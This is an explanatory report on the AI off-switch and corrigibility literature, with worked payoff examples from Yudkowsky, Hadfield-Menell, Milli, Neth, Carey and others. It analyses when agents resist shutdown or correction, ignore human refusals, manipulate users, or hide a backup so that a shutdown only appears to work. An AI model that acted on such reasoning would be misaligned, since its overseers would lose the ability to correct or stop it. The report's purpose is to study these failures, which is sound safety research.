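Suppose the programmers reach for the button while the agent still considers three hypotheses equally likely. The agent can guess which hypothesis is correct and act on it, scoring 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. No compromise between the hypotheses scores better on average than a guess. People left alone would score 0.6 whichever hypothesis is correct. Finding out which one is correct takes time and effort that lower the agent's score by 0.01.

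| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Act now on a guess | ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0 = 0.33 |
| Shut down | 0.6 |
| Learn first, then act | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |

If the agent has to choose between acting now and shutting down, it gains 0.27 by shutting down. If it can also learn first, it loses 0.39 by shutting down, even though its uncertainty about the goal is the same.

The result depends on how well the agent expects to do once it knows the goal. If its best outcome under the correct hypothesis scored only 0.5, learning first would be worth 0.49, less than the 0.6 for shutting down, so it would shut down. Yudkowsky accordingly makes his claim about proposals "scaled to sufficiently high intelligence". The 0.6 also has to include the value of everything people would do after the shutdown, such as building a corrected version of the agent. If the agent expected them to reach 0.995 that way, it would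 also shut down.

### When learning may fail

Suppose that the attempt to learn succeeds only with probability *q*. The agent loses 0.01 whether or not the attempt succeeds. Whether shutting down becomes the better policy depends on *q* and on what the agent does if the attempt fails.

| If learning fails, the agent … | Expected utility of learning first | Shutting down now is better if |
|---|---|---|
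| notices and shuts down then | 0.59 + 0.4*q* | *q* is below 0.025 |
| notices, but can only act on a guess | 0.32 + 0.67*q* | *q* is below 0.415 |
| does not notice and pursues a wrong hypothesis | *q* − 0.01 | *q* is below 0.61 |

In the entry for an agent that can still shut down later, a 5 per cent chance of learning the goal makes learning first worth 0.61. The agent therefore resists shutdown now, although it is 95 per cent certain that it will soon shut itself down. It loses only 0.01 by postponing shutdown, whereas shutting down now would give up the chance of learning. The reasoning is again that of Good's theorem, with a small deduction for obtaining the evidence.

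Such an agent might do no harm while it waited, since it could stop all its other work and just watch. But it would have taken over the decision about when it shuts down, and whether it ever shut down would depend on whether it thought it had learned enough.

If an agent may fail without noticing, the danger of pursuing the wrong goal favours shutdown. If the wrong goal scored −1 instead of 0, shutdown would be better for any *q* below 0.805. But the agent decides using its own estimate of *q*, so an agent that thinks it succeeds 95 per cent of the time will learn first, even if it really succeeds half the time.

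### Losing deference later and resisting now

Yudkowsky's argument contains two claims that need separate support. One is that an agent has no further reason to defer once it has learned what it can. The other is that an agent may resist shutdown even before that point if it foresees that it will have no reason to defer.

The claim about what happens after learning assumes fairly little, and the agent need never have resisted anyone. People may leave it running for years and willingly answer its questions, and their answers gradually remove its reason to defer. It may end up identifying the correct utility function, or it may be left with uncertainty that no evidence can resolve. Either way, it expects to learn nothing more from a human decision, so uncertainty gives it no reason to accept a decision it disagrees with. The claim does assume that the agent has learned both people's preferences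 and the relevant facts. For example, if Rob doesn't know whether Alice has cancelled her trip, he can still learn something from her refusal.

Yudkowsky bases the claim about resisting now on the rule that a Bayesian agent can't expect its beliefs to shift in a particular direction. He argues that if we can predict that the AI will want to run the universe without human interference once it has seen all the evidence, a sufficiently advanced AI can predict this too, and will behave as if it had already updated. In the Arbital article he adds that the AI need not be superhuman to see this, since high human-level reasoning seems enough to him, and perhaps even less would do.

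The agent in the worked example can make such a prediction without knowing which hypothesis is correct. If it learns that *U*₁ is correct, it will prefer acting, worth 1, to shutting down, worth 0.6. The same is true of *U*₂ and *U*₃, so the agent already knows that it will prefer acting to shutting down whichever hypothesis it learns is correct.

But the conclusion that it will behave as if it had already updated does not follow from this alone. Take the agent that may fail to learn without noticing, and let *q* be 0.5. It is certain that it would prefer acting to shutting down if it knew the correct hypothesis. It still shuts down now, because learning first is worth only 0.49. For an agent to resist in advance, it must also meet several conditions:

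- It cares about later results enough to give up something now for the sake of what it will do after learning.
- It expects to do better than people once it has learned.
- It can avoid or survive shutdown until it has learned, and trying to do so is not too costly.
- It can learn without people's permission, or can expect to keep that permission after resisting them.
- It trusts what it will have learned.

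The less damage a failed attempt would do, the smaller the chance of success the agent needs before it resists. Suppose the agent in the worked example avoids shutdown with probability *s*. If it fails, people still switch it off, but the struggle does damage and they reach only 0.5 instead of 0.6. Resisting is then worth 0.99*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*), which is more than 0.6 when *s* is above about 0.2. If a failed attempt did no damage, the agent would resist even with a very small chance of success. It might also avoid shutdown without a struggle. Yudkowsky mentions that an AI could leave a hidden backup elsewhere and let people switch off the original hardware, so that the shutdown only appeared to have worked.

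The need for people's cooperation could restrain some agents. If a machine learned about people only from their answers to its questions, and they stopped answering because it blocked its off switch, it would lose its source. It would do better to ask for more time. If they agreed, there would be no conflict yet, though the machine would still lose its reason to defer once it had learned enough. A machine with a large store of books, letters and recordings could keep learning after people stopped talking to it. Anyone who wants to prevent resistance therefore has to consider what the machine has stored as well as what it can see.

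Researchers have not yet captured much of this in formal models of the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a single decision in 2016 and left sequences of decisions for later. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also leaves a repeated version to future work. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* has only one round too, but it cites the Arbital article among earlier discussions of new incentives to avoid shutdown that may appear over several rounds. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) leaves out time, though it mentions Thornley's observation that an agent may accept a loss now so that it can manipulate the shutdown button later. These models therefore neither prove nor refute the claim that an agent will resist because it expects to learn. That claim rests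 on Yudkowsky's informal argument and whatever small calculations one can do for particular cases.

### Why hiding the evidence does not help

If the problem arises because the agent expects to learn, designers might try to make it believe that it can't. Yudkowsky argues that this would also remove its reason to defer.

Suppose the gardening robot has stopped work and is considering whether to let the owner switch it off and deal with the tree herself. If she would cut the tree down when she wants it gone and water it when she wants to keep it, then leaving it to her gives the right result either way. But a robot that watches from the shed will see whether she picks up the axe or the watering can, and can then finish the job itself, perhaps faster and more neatly. Because her actions depend on what she wants, the robot has a reason to leave the job to her, but it can also learn what she wants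 by watching her.

One could hide her wishes from the robot by making it believe that she will do the same thing whatever she wants. For example, she might prune the tree, which is tolerable whether she wants it gone or wants to keep it, so the robot would learn nothing by watching her. But the robot can prune the tree too, so it doesn't need her. Yudkowsky generalizes this by arguing that if people can do something fairly good under all the remaining hypotheses, the AI can probably do something better under all of them. This contradicts the assumption that no good compromise exists, on which the case for shutting down depended.

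One could even make the robot uncertain about something that no human behaviour reflects and no observation can reveal. It would then have no reason to consult the owner, who knows no more about it than the robot does. Once the robot decided it could learn nothing more, it would be in the same position as the robot with no garden plan to look at, and would protect itself like any agent with a fixed goal.

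This argument is strong but not quite a proof, because an agent can believe that people will act on their knowledge without being able to watch them do it. Suppose the owner keeps her instructions for the tree in a sealed envelope and will open it only when the robot is off. The robot then has a reason to shut down and cannot learn the contents first. The human's knowledge of *U* in the off-switch game is similar, because she reveals it only by deciding. Outside a model, this works only if the robot cannot open the envelope, guess its contents from her other behaviour, or pretend to be off and watch. An agent much more capable than its owner would probably manage at least one of these.

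### What the agent pursues in the end

Yudkowsky uses *T* for the utility function an agent arrives at after updating *M* on all the evidence it can reasonably obtain. *T* is a single fixed utility function even if some uncertainty remains. He uses *V* for what people really value, assuming for simplicity that a utility function can express it. Whether the loss of deference does any harm depends on how far *T* is from *V*.

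If the two were nearly the same, people would not need to correct the agent. They could let it improve itself at any speed and expect a good result. They could even make it cautious while it learned by telling it true facts, such as that the universe is fragile and that it will do much better if it waits another month before trying anything large.

Yudkowsky thinks that a suitable *M* may be much simpler to write than *V*, just as an instruction to find out what someone wants is shorter than a list of everything she wants. But he writes that by 2017 nobody had made a formal proposal that others did not immediately reject. One informal idea, called coherent extrapolated volition, is to do what humans would want if they knew what the AI knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves. He saw no simple way to turn that into an algorithm. For any *M* that people did know how to write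 down, he expected *T* to be very far from *V*.

*Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, an online discussion of the argument, holds that learning facts about people is comparatively easy, and that the hard part is specifying which of those facts determine what the AI should pursue. Even an AI with quite different goals would learn facts about people, if only to deceive them. Aliens would use the same rules of Bayesian updating as humans, but they would build a different meta-utility function. More intelligence and more data help an AI learn the facts, but they do not correct a mistake in the rule for deriving the goal from them.

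In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky lists cases in which a small difference between *T* and *V* might not lead to conflict. Both functions may rank the same outcomes best, even though they disagree about worse ones. The AI may have only a limited task and no interest in what people do elsewhere. It may expect people to find its results good enough not to object. It may also stand to lose more by fighting than it could gain. The argument is therefore about agents whose goals are broad and wrong enough that people would want to stop them.

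### Resistance to changing the meta-utility function

If *T* is going to be wrong, the natural remedy is to correct *M* before the agent finishes learning. But Yudkowsky argues that the agent will by default resist this correction, just as an agent with a fixed utility function resists changes to that function.

Suppose the programmers want to replace *M* with another rule, *N*. After seeing some evidence *E*, an agent with the rule *M* would choose an action *a*ₘ, and an agent with the rule *N* would choose *a*ₙ. The present agent scores both by *M*. Since *a*ₘ is the best available action by that standard,

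*EU*ₘ(*a*ₘ | *E*) ≥ *EU*ₘ(*a*ₙ | *E*)

whatever the evidence turns out to be. The inequality therefore also holds on average, before the agent has seen any evidence. By its own standard, it can't gain from the change, unless the change gives it better evidence or more ability. It expects to lose if there is any chance that *N* would lead it to do something that *M* ranks lower.

For example, a household robot might have a rule to infer what a woman wants only from what she buys. She buys cigarettes every day but tells everyone that she would like to stop. The robot is uncertain which brand she prefers and how many she will need, so it watches her to find out. Its programmers notice the mistake and want to give it a rule that also counts what she says. The current rule scores keeping her supplied at 10 and helping her stop at 2. The robot expects to help her stop if the programmers change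 the rule, so it would accept a loss of almost 8 points to prevent the change. Her statements do not persuade it, because its rule does not count them as evidence.

The robot is certain about the thing the programmers got wrong, as is the agent that Soares and colleagues imagined choosing between opiates and stimulants. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives a starker example, in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only of the colour. It would let people correct it about the colour, but not about whether to make paperclips.

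The designers could write *M* to count complaints, or even the programmers' attempt to change *M*, as evidence about the right utility function. The robot would then change its conduct when the programmers complained, but *M* would still determine how much weight their complaints had. If the programmers thought this weight was wrong and tried to change it, they would again be trying to replace *M*, and the robot would have the same reason to resist. It has this reason even before it learns anything about the woman, because the reason comes from *M* and not from the evidence.

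## When humans make mistakes: how confidence ends deference, 2017 to 2025

A robot that is certain an action is good has no reason to consult a person who might wrongly stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in 2016, and their Theorem 2 showed that an uncertain robot may also do better not to ask. The uncertain robot stops deferring once it expects mistaken answers to cause more harm than correct ones prevent. At that point it may still have real doubts about the action and much left to learn.

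### The error rate a robot will tolerate

Theorem 2 assumes that the robot's belief follows a bell curve and that the human's mistakes follow a particular formula. Tobias Wängberg and colleagues dropped both assumptions in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They need only five quantities: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case.

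The first three can be combined into two amounts:

The expected gain from correctly approving the action is *G* = Pr(*U* > 0) · E[*U* | *U* > 0], and the expected loss that a correct veto avoids is *L* = Pr(*U* < 0) · E[−*U* | *U* < 0].

A robot that acts without asking gets *G* − *L* on average. Suppose the human refuses a good action with probability *e*₁ and allows a bad one with probability *e*₂. Asking her is then worth (1 − *e*₁)*G* − *e*₂*L*, which is more than acting is worth when

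(1 − *e*₂)*L* > *e*₁*G*.

The left side is the loss that her correct vetoes prevent, and the right side is the gain that her mistaken vetoes throw away. If she is equally likely to err in either direction, with probability *e*, the condition becomes

*e* < *L* / (*G* + *L*).

This threshold applies to a robot that would otherwise act. (For one that would otherwise switch itself off, *G* replaces *L* in the numerator.) *L* is also the robot's incentive to defer to a human who never errs, so the threshold falls as that incentive shrinks.

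The table applies the formula to Rob, the assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Neth gives the threshold of about 1.2 per cent for the case where Rob believes the booking's value to Alice lies between −10 and 90. The other two thresholds were calculated for this report.

| Rob's belief about the booking's value | *L* | *G* | Error rate above which Rob stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
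| uniform from −40 to 60 | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| uniform from −10 to 90 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| uniform from −1 to 99 | 0.005 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

For a uniform belief from −*a* to *b*, with *b* at least as large as *a*, the threshold is *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²). The squares appear because bad outcomes become both rarer and milder as *a* shrinks.

When Rob's belief about the hotel's value ranges from −10 to 90, it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Alice would dislike the hotel. If Alice answers wrongly one time in fifty, Rob is five times as likely to be wrong about the hotel as she is. It still books without asking, because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average and a correct one saves only 5.

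The threshold also falls if Rob's best guess stays the same but its belief narrows. If that belief is a bell curve with a mean of 10, the threshold is 22 per cent at a standard deviation of 20, 7 per cent at 10 and 0.4 per cent at 5. Even if Alice remains as reliable as before, a robot that keeps learning will eventually find her too unreliable to defer to.

The result in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* multiplies the human's error rate by the average stake, which is exact only if she errs equally often at high and low stakes. If she errs mostly when little is at stake, her mistakes do less harm than the formula implies, and the robot should tolerate more of them.

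### How obedience falls with experience

Rob might become more confident by doing what Alice says for a while. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns this way. In each round, a human orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The human knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and does whatever is best according to that estimate.

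Suppose a woman always prefers either coffee or tea, and orders the one she prefers nine times out of ten. Her robot starts with no idea which she prefers, so it follows her first order. If she orders coffee twice and then tea, the evidence still favours coffee by nine to one, so the robot brings coffee. On the third order, a robot that always obeys brings the right drink 90 per cent of the time, and one that learns from her orders does so 97 per cent of the time.

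Milli and colleagues call the probability that the robot follows an order its *obedience*, and the average extra reward it earns compared with following every order its *autonomy advantage*. They prove that the best possible robot never has a negative autonomy advantage, and that it follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As the robot's estimate approaches the truth, its obedience approaches the proportion of her orders that are best. The coffee robot ends up following nine orders in ten, the ones that match what it would have done anyway.

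In simulations with ten possible actions per round, the robot obeyed less and less until it followed only the best orders. A human who made more mistakes slowed the robot's learning because her orders were poorer evidence, but disobeying her eventually brought a larger advantage.

This supports Yudkowsky's claim about what happens after learning, and the robot can learn enough from the human's orders alone, without diaries or hotel reviews. The model does not test his further claim that an agent may resist before it has learned, because the rounds are independent and the robot cannot act in one round to protect its freedom of action in the next.

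The robot can also obey blindly for a fixed number of rounds, or with a probability that gradually falls to zero. It eventually gains the same advantage, so this precaution only postpones the loss of obedience. Alternatively, the robot can ignore its prior and assume whatever preferences make the orders so far most probable. If the human is noisily rational, such a robot follows any first order that would be best under some preferences it considers possible, whereas a robot that uses its prior may refuse that order. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now because their models of what people want will almost certainly contain mistakes.

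### Hearing an answer and having to follow it

The coffee robot uses an order as evidence and then makes its own choice, whereas a robot that defers in the off-switch game has to do what the human decides. Neth shows that this difference matters as soon as the human's answers can be misleading.

Suppose Rob's belief again ranges from −10 to 90, and Alice's answer is misleading 2 per cent of the time. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking and doing as she says is worth 0.98 × 40.5 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 39.68, so Rob does better to book without asking. If he could listen to her answer and then choose freely, that would also be worth 40, because he would book whatever she said.

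In a thousand such bookings, Alice would dislike the hotel in 100 cases and correctly refuse it in 98 of them. She would like it in the other 900 and refuse it by mistake in 18. Of her 116 refusals, 84 per cent would be correct. But if Rob ignored them all, it would gain 45 for each of the 18 mistaken refusals, or 810, and lose 5 for each of the 98 correct ones, or 490. Rob therefore books the hotel even though it thinks Alice's refusal is probably correct.

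At an error rate of 1 per cent, there would be 9 mistaken refusals and 99 correct ones. Ignoring all of them would gain 405 and lose 495, so Rob would respect refusals even if it were allowed to ignore them.

The analogy between deference and Good's theorem on free information therefore holds only partly. Neth points out that the theorem assumes the agent has the same options after learning as before. When Rob defers, it gains information but loses the option of booking after Alice refuses. That option is worthless in the original game, where Alice is perfectly rational, so the difference has no effect there. If she can make mistakes, the option may have value, and a robot that would always accept free information may still refuse to defer.

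An answer might mislead for many reasons. A noisy line might turn a "yes" into a "no", which an engineer could perhaps fix. But Alice might also lie about what she wants, deceive herself about it or have a strategic reason to misstate it. Neth argues that if designers made Rob ignore these possibilities, its picture of people would be so naive that it would do badly at many tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and people would be unlikely to use it for anything important.

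Rob could also ask again. If Alice's errors at the 2 per cent rate are independent, a second refusal is so unlikely to be a mistake that Rob does better to respect it. Booking unless she refuses twice is worth 40.46, close to the 40.5 that Rob would get from a perfectly reliable Alice. With the belief from −1 to 99, Rob would need three refusals before respecting her answer. A robot in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) behaves somewhat like this, though its goal is instead to increase people's power to achieve their own ends. In a minimal model with a 10 per cent human error rate, it asks back twice before it obeys a command. Asking again does not help if all of Alice's answers are wrong for the same reason, such as self-deception.

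### Whether the robot is right to ignore a refusal

Rob is arguably right not to defer, since Alice's mistaken refusals would lose more value in total than her correct ones would preserve. Neth agrees that Rob is acting rationally, and that its conduct looks acceptable from outside if its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe without requiring them to write down the correct reward function. If Rob's deference depends on its prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

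Suppose Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, an example Neth takes from Russell. Rob is quite confident that people would accept this and thinks their answer might mislead it, so it goes ahead without asking.

Whether Rob does this depends on how bad it thinks the plan could be. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that the plan is worth 10, but sees a 0.1 per cent chance that it is worth −5,000. Then *G* is 9.99 and *L* is 5, so Rob asks even if people's answers are wrong a third of the time. If it thinks the worst case is −50, *L* is only 0.05, and Rob stops asking once the error rate reaches 0.5 per cent. A robot can therefore be nearly certain that a plan is good and still defer to quite unreliable people, as long as it gives enough weight to the small chance of a catastrophe. Designers can't count on this if the robot starts out believing that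 a real catastrophe is impossible or harmless.

Neth argues that such failures would matter even if they were rare, because a single one could do irreversible damage, and that people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time. An error rate of 1.2 per cent is not especially pessimistic, and at any error rate above zero, an agent that is confident enough will stop deferring.

### Agents that would rather not learn

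In the cases so far, Rob accepts free information, but Neth also argues that some AI agents might reject it. Good's theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update correctly, and an AI system might not meet either condition.

Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes. An agent that follows one may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. An agent that uses a range of probabilities when it lacks the information to choose a single one may do the same. An anonymous referee suggested that if such designs are risky, people should not build them. Neth grants that this is reasonable but adds that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and may want their machines to be too.

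There is also no known efficient general method for correct updating, and with continuous quantities it is in general not computable at all, so real machines can at best approximate it. A sufficiently advanced agent would also realise that it is a physical system whose updating might malfunction. Suppose Rob expects to misread Alice's refusal as approval, or the reverse, one time in fifty, and to act on the misreading. In the case above, listening to her is then worth 39.68, so Rob does better to book without listening, even if Alice never makes a mistake.

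This argument is weaker than the one about misleading answers. It shows that any chance of faulty updating makes it rational to reject free information in *some* situation, but not that such situations are common or that much is at stake in them. Still, it is enough to rule out the guarantee Russell hoped for when he proposed "provably beneficial" AI. According to Neth, proofs that rest on strong assumptions about how the agent reasons may not apply to the machines people actually build, while proofs that rest on weak ones do not establish much.

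### A robot that keeps only its best guess

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* connects the off switch to the methods engineers use to learn preferences from data. In a signalling game, one player knows something and sends a message to another, who then acts. Here the message is a list of the human's choices between pairs of options. In the paper's example, she compares risottos that differ only in the amount of butter, and the robot infers her taste from her choices. The robot then comes up with a new recipe, and it can cook that, stick to the best one she knows, or let her decide.

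As in the 2016 results, if a person sometimes errs, the robot defers to her only when it is uncertain enough about her taste. But in this model a robot can lack uncertainty without knowing what she likes. This happens whenever its learning method produces a single estimate of her taste and no measure of how far off the estimate might be. Such a robot behaves like one that has learned everything, even if it has seen only a few comparisons and its estimate is wrong.

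A simulation illustrates this. In each of 1,000 runs, a human with a randomly generated taste gave the robot 30 comparisons, some of them mistaken. A robot that kept only the most probable estimate of her taste never deferred to her. Three other methods tracked the remaining uncertainty with varying accuracy, and all three led the robot to defer in some runs, with small differences between them. The paper therefore recommends against building such robots with models that give no measure of uncertainty, such as ordinary neural networks. Following this advice would prevent a robot from losing its reason to defer before the evidence justifies it, but the robot could still lose that reason later, as more comparisons came in.

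The model can also include the effort the human makes to answer. When answering takes some effort, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who never errs, because the robot would learn nothing in return for her effort.

In a follow-up, Benavoli and colleagues describe how people can look less reliable than they are. A woman may be unable to rank a quiet mountain hotel against a lively one by the sea. If she has to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can always rank her options will interpret the change as an error. People who compare a language model's answers for training also usually have to pick one. A system that learned from such choices could overestimate how often people err, and would then defer to them less than it should. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they cannot compare two options, and building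 systems that can represent this.

### When each side knows something the other does not

An agent may also avoid shutdown when the human never errs and both want the same thing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. In its main example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, written for either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs for both of them:

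| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The −5 is for a crash. The −1 is for code that fails harmlessly.

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. The woman knows only her own version. If it is 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If it is 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1.

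They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Running old code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When the code is new, she refuses on version 1.0, which avoids the crash, and agrees on version 2.0. Asking is therefore worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2.5 = 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well. The assistant runs the code without asking her half the time, although she is perfectly rational and would have refused in half of those cases.

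If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always leave the decision to her. They would then run the code only when it worked, and the expected payoff would rise to 2. The payoff would also be 2 if she told the assistant which version she had, but then the assistant would never need to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves in general that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and that the AI never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. The second result is a one-round counterpart of fully updated deference, and it holds even if neither of them knows all the facts.

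An AI may defer less when the human knows more. In one of the paper's variants, the assistant always asks the woman when she sees only the first digit of her version number, but asks her only half the time when she sees the whole number. Seeing the whole number lets the two of them avoid the one disastrous combination and run the code in every other case, but only if the assistant sometimes bypasses her. In other examples, the AI defers less when it can send the human more messages, or when it has less information of its own.

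More information never lowers the expected payoff if the human and the AI both play as well as possible. It can lower the payoff if the human ignores what the AI's decision to ask reveals about the situation. The AI could then have an incentive to keep her less informed.

The paper leaves open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. In the file-deletion game, bypassing the human does no harm, because it raises the payoff she wants to maximise. It becomes a concern if the model's payoffs leave out something she cares about, since the AI would then avoid shutdown to pursue an incomplete version of what she wants.

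## When the agent learns the wrong answer: misspecified assumptions from 2017 on

If Rob has learned exactly what Alice wants and knows the relevant facts, she loses little when it stops asking her about hotels. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) prove a version of this for assistance games, in which the agent will shut down whenever people, going by what they know, would be better off if it did. This requires the agent to know their preferences for certain, know everything they have observed, and control whether it shuts down. People must also never ask it to shut down when it should carry on.

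Such an agent does the right thing because its beliefs about people are correct, and it need not obey them. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a chatbot manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. It stops exactly when stopping is best for her. But if she changed her mind and wanted it to do as she said, it would still do the opposite, and she would be better off if it were switched off.

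An agent that has learned the wrong objective also has no reason to accept correction. In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), a blog post about assistance games, Gleave imagines a robot that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, a robot that was unsure might change its mind, but this one may decide that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes and bring her vanilla anyway.

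### How learning can end in the wrong objective

An agent may learn the wrong objective because its prior excludes the true one, because it misunderstands how people's behaviour reflects what they want, or because the evidence fits more than one objective.

Suppose a robot assumes that a woman wants either vanilla or chocolate ice cream, but she has given up sugar and wants neither. The robot gives zero probability to her wanting no ice cream. Bayesian updating multiplies this probability by a number that depends on the evidence, so it stays at zero whatever she does. However often she pushes the bowl away, the robot will only try to work out which flavour she prefers.

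A robot can also go wrong when its prior includes the truth. Suppose the woman loves chocolate and asks for it every day. The robot starts with even odds between chocolate and vanilla. It assumes that people who love chocolate ask for it 60 per cent of the time, and that people who love vanilla are so embarrassed that they ask for chocolate 80 per cent of the time. Each request for chocolate multiplies the odds in favour of vanilla by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. After ten requests the robot is 95 per cent sure that she loves vanilla, and after twenty it is 99.7 per cent sure.

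A wrong model of people can also make an agent prefer manipulating them to listening to them. Carey and Everitt describe a system that has to match a person's preference among three options. If it does what she reports wanting, without manipulating her, it scores ⅔ on average. It expects to score more by manipulating her and then correcting for how this distorts her report. But if the manipulation affects her differently than the system assumed, it corrects wrongly and scores −⅔, when it could have scored 0 by shutting down.

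Sometimes the evidence fits two possible goals equally well. Suppose a woman praises her cleaning robot whenever the room looks tidy. She would do this whether she wanted her things put away properly or cared only how the room looked. As long as she never checks under the bed, the robot learns nothing about which of these she wants, and its probabilities stay where its designers set them. If those probabilities favour appearances, the robot may push everything under the bed.

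### A robot that no move can correct

Even partly informative evidence can leave a person unable to correct a robot. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks, and the robot knows that the person wants one of two shapes. They have already stacked one block on another. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block, and the robot places the last.

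The robot assumes that she builds as she would if she were alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would then have to put her block at the side, while someone who wanted the tall one could equally well put it at the side or on top. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is *b*, its posterior after she puts a block at the side is

*b* / (*b* + ½(1 − *b*)) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

If *b* is 0.2, this comes to 0.33. The robot still thinks the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes it. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot takes this as proof that she wants the tall shape and puts the last block at the side. She gets the tall shape either way, and the same is true whenever *b* is below ⅓. (The analysis leaves out unusual moves, such as putting a block far away from the others.)

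The problem goes away if the robot instead assumes that the human chooses her move to inform it. It can then interpret a block at the side as a request for the wide shape and a block on top as a request for the tall one. She can get either shape, however unlikely the robot thought it was, unless the robot had ruled it out completely. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in games where each goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by sending it. They tested the method only on this simple block-building task, and leave games where one move could signal several goals to later work.

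### An agent with a sign error

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which Yudkowsky's institute supported, studies agents with errors they cannot detect. It adapts Milli and colleagues' model of a robot that receives orders from a person. Only the person knows the number θ that determines what she wants. In the original model, the robot knows how the reward depends on θ, but in Carey's version it may have this rule wrong. Carey also added an off state, which the robot can enter only at certain points, where the person can order it to shut down.

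In Carey's games, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The AI can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The programmers give the AI the right formula with probability 0.9. Otherwise they make a sign error, and the AI scores the risky option as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The AI does not know that its formula may be wrong. It assumes that the person gives the best order more than 99 per cent of the time.

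A working AI follows her orders because it can infer θ from them. A faulty AI takes the risky option whatever she says, because under the two values of θ it considers, that option is worth 2 or 54, while the safe option is worth 1. It treats an order to take the safe option as a mistake, so it remains as uncertain about θ as it was at the start but has no reason to obey.

When θ is 0, the risky option is the right one, and she gets 2 from either AI. When θ is 1, she gets 1 from a working AI and −50 from a faulty one. The most she can expect on average is therefore

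0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Carey then lets her order the AI to shut down after it has started towards the risky option. Shutting down is worth 0, so she would avoid the loss of 50 if the AI obeyed. But the faulty AI expects to get 2 or 54 by carrying on, so it ignores the order. In terms of the off-switch game, it doesn't know how large *U* is but is certain that *U* is positive.

The numbers are artificial. If the sign error had a probability below about 6 per cent, she would come out ahead on average, but she still could not prevent the loss when the error occurred and θ was 1. Carey writes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem, though researchers disagree about how likely a badly wrong prior is.

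Carey's result does not contradict the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues or Milli and colleagues. Those theorems assume that the AI has the correct posterior over θ. The faulty AI has an incorrect posterior, and further evidence does not bring it closer to the truth.

### Making the agent obey

Next, Carey hard-codes the AI to shut down whenever the person orders it to. The person can now order it to take the safe option, and then order it to shut down if it starts to take the risky one. She gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

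This works only if the AI has to pass through a point where the person can order it to shut down. If the faulty AI can avoid that point, it does, because she might give the order there, if only by mistake. Carey tries to remove this incentive by changing the reward the AI gets for shutting down. The table shows the four scenarios in which the design fails. Together, these scenarios violate the first four of the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button. The payoffs come from the 2018 conference version.

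| Scenario | What the AI does | Condition it violates | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides for itself whether to shut down | If faulty, ignores the order | It has an incentive to shut down when told to | Negative |
| The AI has to obey, but can avoid the point where she can give the order | If faulty, avoids that point | It has no incentive to prevent the order; machines it builds also obey | Negative |
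| As above, but the AI gets 100 for shutting down | Shuts down even if it is working properly | It has no incentive to cause its own shutdown | 0 |
| As above, but the AI gets as much for shutting down as for carrying on, plus 0.01 for avoiding that point | If faulty, avoids that point | It has no incentive to prevent the order; machines it builds also obey | Negative |

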